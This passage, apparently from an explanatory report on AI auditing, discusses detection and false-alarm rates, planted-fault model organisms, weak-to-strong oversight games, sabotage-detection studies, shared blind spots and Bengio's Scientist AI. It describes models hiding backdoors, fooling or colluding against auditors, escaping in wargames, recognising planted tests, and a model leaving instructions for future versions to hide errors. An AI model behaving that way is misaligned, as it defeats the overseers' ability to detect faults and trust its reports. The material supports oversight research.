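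An agent with the right evidence may still draw the wrong conclusion. For models that became more cheerful as a conversation went on, the Petri summaries plainly described the growing enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. Anyone choosing tools for an AI auditor should therefore test each tool with the agent that will use it.

### What an alarm is worth

To estimate how likely a flagged model is to be faulty, a regulator needs to know the false alarm rate and how common faults are, as well as the detection rate.

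Here is an illustration. Suppose an AI auditor detects 58% of faulty models, wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and examines models of which one in 50 is faulty. The 58% is borrowed from AuditBench's best tool, while the other two figures are assumptions. Out of 5,000 models, the auditor would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Sound | 490 | 4,410 | 4,900 |
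| Total | 548 | 4,452 | 5,000 |

Only 58 of the 548 alarms are true, or about 11%. Of the 4,452 models that pass, 42 are faulty, or about 1%. A pass gives limited reassurance, because only 2% of the models were faulty to begin with and passing roughly halves that risk.

There aren't 5,000 frontier models, but the same arithmetic applies if the auditor checks 100 checkpoints for 50 different faults each.

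A lower false alarm rate would make alarms much more reliable. If the auditor wrongly flagged only 1% of sound models, 54% of its alarms would be true. If its detection rate rose to 90% instead, only about 16% of its alarms would be true. A pass would be stronger evidence that a model is sound, though, since only about 0.2% of the models that passed would be faulty. If the auditor detected only 22% of faults, the average in AuditBench's hardest group, about 1.7% of the models that passed would be faulty, and a pass would be almost no evidence that a model is sound.

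The false alarm rate is the least well-supported number in this calculation. AuditBench can't be used to measure it, because all 56 of its models have a planted fault and the agent always gives ten guesses. Since the agent can't report that a model has no fault, even the 58% is only a rough substitute for the chance that a yes-or-no auditor would raise an alarm.

The smaller experiments included too few sound models to establish the false alarm rate. The auditors in the first phase of the sandbagging game flagged all three sound models, while the researcher in Anthropic's sabotage experiment flagged neither of two. The second result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. If an auditor flagged ten of 100 sound models, researchers could put the rate between about 5% and 18%, which would be precise enough for a regulator to plan how many people it needs to check the alarms.

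### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model further on one narrow subject. A fault that arises by itself is more likely to be a side effect of training on many subjects at once. An auditor that is good at finding planted faults may therefore be poor at finding natural ones.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides direct evidence that narrow training leaves marks on a model. It compared the activity inside 33 narrowly trained models with the activity in the original models, using only the first few words of random web pages. The differences often revealed the subject of the extra training. An AI agent that could see them was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only send prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying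 the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. The finding matters most for white-box tools, and the comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which an outside auditor often won't have.

More realistic training can make a planted fault harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train harmless habits into 61 small models, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but white-box tools still found the habit much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when they had mixed the examples that taught it into a stage of the model's ordinary training.

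Szablewski and colleagues conclude that existing models with planted faults are doubtful substitutes for models with real faults when researchers test white-box tools. But their models had only about a billion weights, and they deliberately chose settings in which chatting with a model revealed almost nothing about its fault. The study therefore provides little evidence about the prompting tools that did best on AuditBench.

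Planting a fault carelessly can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) say researchers should check that a planted-fault model still has its general abilities and writes naturally, as well as that it shows the fault. They describe a released model that had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". When they asked it to explain a decision, it gave no reasons, which left an auditor with less evidence.

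Researchers planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Among the models with this racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about it. Among models with a bias about women, those that had kept more of their ability to chat revealed less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that more realistic models aren't always harder to audit. Unrealistic models can therefore make auditing look either easier or harder than it is.

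Planting a fault can introduce others that nobody intended. A mistake in the training data taught some early AuditBench models to write the user's next message, and the researchers found this in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor that reported this defect would have been right but earned no credit, because it wasn't the planted fault.

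AI auditors also find some behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's third agent noticed behaviours in Claude 4 that the company then described in the model's system card, including what it calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that such agents are useful on real models, but their success rate there can't be calculated because nobody knows how much they missed.

A better test would use real faults. Companies keep old checkpoints, and some contain faults that users, staff or outside testers discovered later. OpenAI, for example, could give auditors two checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, one from before the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and one from the period when it did, without telling them which was which. Researchers could also plant the same fault in another model and compare how often auditors found each version. If the rates were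 about equal over a few dozen such faults, the planted-fault method would deserve much more trust. If the rates differed but the same tools worked best on both, planted faults would still be useful for choosing tools.

Testing AI auditors on an archive of known faults would require a model that had not read about those faults in its training data, so faults that companies never made public would be best. Even this test would probably overstate the auditors' ability, because the archive would contain only faults that somebody had found.

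## Whether an older or weaker AI can audit a newer one

People trust an AI auditor mostly because they have used it for a year, tested it on planted faults and learned where it goes wrong. By then developers have released a better model, so a trusted auditor is usually older than the model it has to check, and often less capable. The newest model might make a better auditor, but nobody has examined it for long. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a trusted auditor that may not understand the target and a newer one that understands it but may have the same faults.

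Weaker models already audit stronger ones. AISI, for example, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. AuditBench, the largest planted-fault experiment, doesn't test how well this works, because Sheshadri and colleagues used an auditor that was newer than its targets, which they had built from Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024.

### What favours each side

A more capable target could fool a weaker auditor by recognising the auditor's tests and behaving well in them. It may also write a program that the auditor can't follow and give a convincing but false explanation of what the program does. It may also be good at predicting what the auditor will look for.

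But an auditor has advantages over its target that a chess player doesn't have over an opponent. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the activity inside the target, while the target receives only the auditor's messages. The auditor can also roll a conversation back and try again, and the target retains nothing from the earlier attempt. A regulator can run a thousand copies of the auditor at once. The auditor only has to expose a fault once, so if each attempt has a 5% chance of doing so, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance.

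In practice, though, an auditor's attempts to find a fault are not independent. If the auditor lacks the knowledge to recognise a fault, its hundredth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as its first. One fault may be enough to delay a release, but the developer has to know about the others before it can fix the model.

### Games between unequal models

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as research into ways for a weaker AI system to reliably supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance that oversight succeeds falls as the gap in skill grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent.

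They expressed skill in Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers gave each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. An overseer rated 100 points below its opponent should win 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points below should win 9%. They measured general skill by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines to show how much general skill helped in each role.

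The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's:

| Game | What the overseer does | What the opponent does | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss who the secret killer is and vote players out | The killer eliminates villagers and tries to avoid suspicion | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The debaters argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
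| Backdoor Code | Reads a program and flags hidden malicious behaviour | Hides such behaviour in a program that still passes its ordinary tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Tries to win people's trust and escape within five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate seems to have helped the judge very little at this gap. Its result looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. Debate is meant to help a weak judge because, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, competition can bring out information the judge would otherwise miss.

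These low figures are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines continue without levelling off. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest opponents got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. More capable opponents won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no harder to spot.

In the other three games, extra general skill helped the overseer more than it helped the opponent. This suggests that some kinds of oversight may get easier as both sides improve, provided the overseer keeps up. The games also left out most of an auditor's advantages, such as inspecting the opponent's network or replaying a lost game until the overseer wins. But the opponents deceived only because they were instructed to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do it differently.

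### A chain of auditors

A chain of audits can bridge a large gap between auditor and target. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, until the last auditor is close to the target in capability. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general skill would each win a game half the time, and general skill counts fully in that game. Across a 400-point gap, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time, which is worse than using a single overseer.

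Suppose the rules favour the overseer by 400 points. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time, but with four steps the chain's success rate falls to 52%. A chain therefore helps when the audit already favours the auditor, but too many steps reduce the benefit. Giving the auditor better access and records is probably a better use of effort than adding steps.

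The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a faulty model that passed the first step would become the auditor in the second. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight procedures in production, so there is no practical record to compare with the theory.

### What the experiments of 2026 add

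The most relevant new result is from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A human researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Auditors received the full record of one experiment at a time and had to judge whether and how it had been sabotaged. Twenty-five of the auditors were people, who had 90 minutes per record and help from AI. The other nine were AI models working alone.

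Given one sabotaged and one honest record, people rated the sabotaged one more suspicious about 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-6 Astra did so 74% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 73% of the time, but with so few experiments, their lead over people could be due to chance. People fully identified 17% of the planted flaws, Astra 26% and Fable 5.1 32%.

Across the nine models, a measure of general capability correlated at 0.84 with the score for identifying flaws. This is a bad sign for older auditors, at least when they have to follow long and unfamiliar work. But the saboteur was a person, so the experiment does not directly measure how well auditors do against a stronger AI. The saboteur could also partly predict which attacks auditors would catch. No auditor, human or AI, found any of the flaws in the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to detect.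 A target that could make such predictions would weaken the advantage an auditor gets from having many attempts.

Two other studies found no clear link between capability and auditing skill. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested how much harm ten open models let through when they could not see an agent's goal. The largest, R1-Llama-70B, did worst, with a leak rate of 0.97, while the much smaller Gemma-3-12B had a rate of 0.16. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave nine models a monitoring task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The models did only slightly better than chance, and the more capable ones did no better than the rest, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

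In the second study, the models struggled largely because they did not know what to look for. When the researchers told seven of them what to compare, their average accuracy rose from 59% to 84%. Capability may matter most for open-ended work, which would help reconcile the studies. An auditor who must find an unknown flaw in a research project has to understand the project, but one with precise instructions may only have to compare two lists. An older model is better suited to the second kind of job.

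The auditor's roles also differ in difficulty. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, separated the model that conducts the conversation from the judge that scores it, using scenarios written for Norway. They took GPT-5's scores as the reference. The smallest judge, with 4 billion weights, dismissed 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated as serious. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion weights both dismissed only about 10%, and GPT-5 itself dismissed 4% when it did the job again. Above a certain size, then, a bigger judge gained little. (GPT-5 may itself have missed failures, which this comparison can't reveal.)

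Which model held the conversation mattered more than which model judged it. A weak one did not press the target hard enough to expose its faults. A very strong one pushed even the safer models into failure, which helped find faults but made it hard to compare models. An older model may therefore judge finished transcripts well while a newer one conducts the conversations.

### Shared blind spots

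If one auditor is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to add a second. This helps less if both miss the same faults.

AI judges also tend to be lenient towards models like themselves. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models favour their own output. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, showed that the bias extends to other models that make similar mistakes. They had nine judges mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller Qwen model did worse than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which were marked against an answer key, scoring 41% to Llama's 51%.

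All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Some of this may come from shared errors rather than favouritism, because a judge that gets a question wrong will tend to accept the same wrong answer from another model. An auditor can miss a fault in the same way, even if it isn't biased towards the target.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the overlap in mistakes among auditors in 2026 may be larger or smaller. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that models from two companies make independent mistakes.

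The cost of shared blind spots is easy to calculate. Suppose two auditors each miss a share m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The chance that both miss a fault is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that both auditors would miss a fault if their misses were unrelated. The second is the extra risk from their similarity. If each auditor misses 42% of faults, as the best tool in AuditBench does, the pair misses 18% when r is 0, 30% when r is 0.5, and 42% when r is 1, in which case the second auditor adds nothing.

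More auditors of the same kind may not solve the problem, because extra copies of a model can catch faults that one copy missed by chance but not faults that the model lacks the knowledge to detect. For example, a correlation of 0.5 could arise if about 27% of faults are invisible to all such auditors and each auditor misses some of the others independently. The first two auditors together would miss 30% of faults, and a thousand would still miss 27%.

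The sabotage experiment provides evidence of this overlap. A single report by GPT-6 Astra scored 33% for identifying flaws, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. The best of two reports scored 42%, but would have scored about 54% if their successes had been unrelated. Shenoy and colleagues also found that several models each identified at least one flaw that every human auditor missed, and that people identified one that every model missed. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not fully diagnosed by any person or model.

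A regulator who wants two auditors should therefore consider how often both miss the same fault, as well as how good each one is. Suppose her best auditor misses 42% of faults. If she adds another that also misses 42%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair would miss 30%. If she instead adds a weaker one that misses 50%, but whose misses are independent of the first auditor's, the pair would miss 21%. An older model can be worth keeping for this reason, even when it is the worse auditor.

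Choosing auditors from different developers is a sensible way to look for such a pair, but the regulator would have to test them on the same planted faults to measure their overlap. She should also avoid using only a target's close relatives as its auditors, since AI models might collude as well as make the same mistakes.

### Who audits the auditor

If every AI auditor needs another AI to audit it, the checking never ends. Accountants have a similar problem, which regulators handle with inspections and rules on independence. People can end the chain of AI auditors by testing an auditor on planted faults, spot-checking its work or relying on evidence they can verify themselves.

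Planted faults show whether an auditor is able to find things. Gautam and colleagues suggest three checks that need no agreed list of right answers:

- **Does the score respond to a known difference?** They compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests they had removed. With reliable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen ordinary model's run scored higher than a run of an altered copy at least 89% of the time.
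- **Does the score depend mainly on the target?** The target had the largest effect on the scores, but the choice of auditor and judge also had substantial effects.
- **Does the score stay the same when the audit is repeated?** For the ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points.

They stress that an auditor can pass all three checks and still measure something that matters little in real use. The checks also test skill rather than honesty, so an AI auditor that recognised the planted cases could do well on them and still let a real fault through. A regulator could make this harder by mixing planted cases with real ones and keeping the auditor from learning which are which.

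People can spot-check an AI auditor's reports without relying on another model's honesty, but they have to be able to judge the work. In the sabotage experiment, people could barely tell honest research from sabotaged research after 90 minutes, even with AI help. Spot checks are worthwhile if each report makes a claim that a person can verify, such as that a quoted message is in the log. They are much less reliable if the person has to redo the auditor's reasoning about a large project.

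Evidence that people can verify is important because they don't have to trust the auditor that found it. For example, an auditor that suspects a backdoor can provide the exact input that triggers it, and a person can run the program and see what happens without understanding how the auditor found the input. A regulator could let the newest, least trusted model search for faults, then have an older model and a person check whatever it reports. This arrangement suits both models because finding a fault takes more skill than confirming one.

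However, this works only when the auditor reports a fault. An auditor that finds nothing has no input to hand over, and a person can't tell whether it searched honestly, searched badly or hid what it found. Accepting a clean result still means trusting the auditor. The regulator can reduce the need for trust, but not remove it, by asking for a record of what the auditor tried, measuring its miss rate on planted faults and requiring a second auditor with different blind spots.

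### A checker without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks it may be possible to build a checker that is both highly capable and trustworthy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals of its own. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, according to *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025).

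A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data, favouring simple ones that fit the data well. The other would use many of these theories to answer a question with a probability. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, including false statements. A Scientist AI would treat "somebody wrote that the bridge is safe" as the fact to explain, and estimate separately whether the bridge is safe.

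One of the main uses of the Scientist AI would be as a guardrail for AI agents. For example, if an agent is about to install new software on a hospital's computers, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance of serious harm when the hospital's limit is 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the installation.

Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards against the system developing goals. Its training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data, never for changing anything in the world. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it would have no reason to choose an answer for its effect on them. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would take longer to describe, and so be less probable. Ten extra bits of description would make it about a thousand times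 less likely before any data is considered.

They also argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to the single best answer to each question, so it would become safer as it became more capable. If they are right, regulators would no longer have to choose between a trusted auditor and a capable one. But their paper is a research plan, not a report on a finished system.

Critics doubt that a very capable predictor would stay free of goals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader argues that a system powerful enough to form theories about the world would probably form theories about itself. In the reader's view, any mismatch between the system's picture of the world and reality could then produce something equivalent to lasting goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would fail in the same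 kinds of ways as agents, and that the method has practical and theoretical weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues do not expect agency to emerge, but they agree that the risk needs more research.

Another limitation is that a prediction for a world in which nobody reads the answer may be wrong in the real world, where people act on it. This matters more for predicting how customers or attackers will behave after an audit report comes out than for determining whether a program contains a backdoor, because the program is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer.

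A Scientist AI would also suit some parts of an audit better than others. It could replace Petri's judge, since it would only have to read a transcript and estimate the probability that the target had deceived the user. Petri's auditor has to plan and keep changing its approach, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues mean by an agent. They think a system without goals could still design good experiments, so a Scientist AI might suggest the next prompt and leave a person or a simple program to send it. Researchers would have to test such an auditor on both models with planted faults and sound models to find out whether it misses less than existing auditors.
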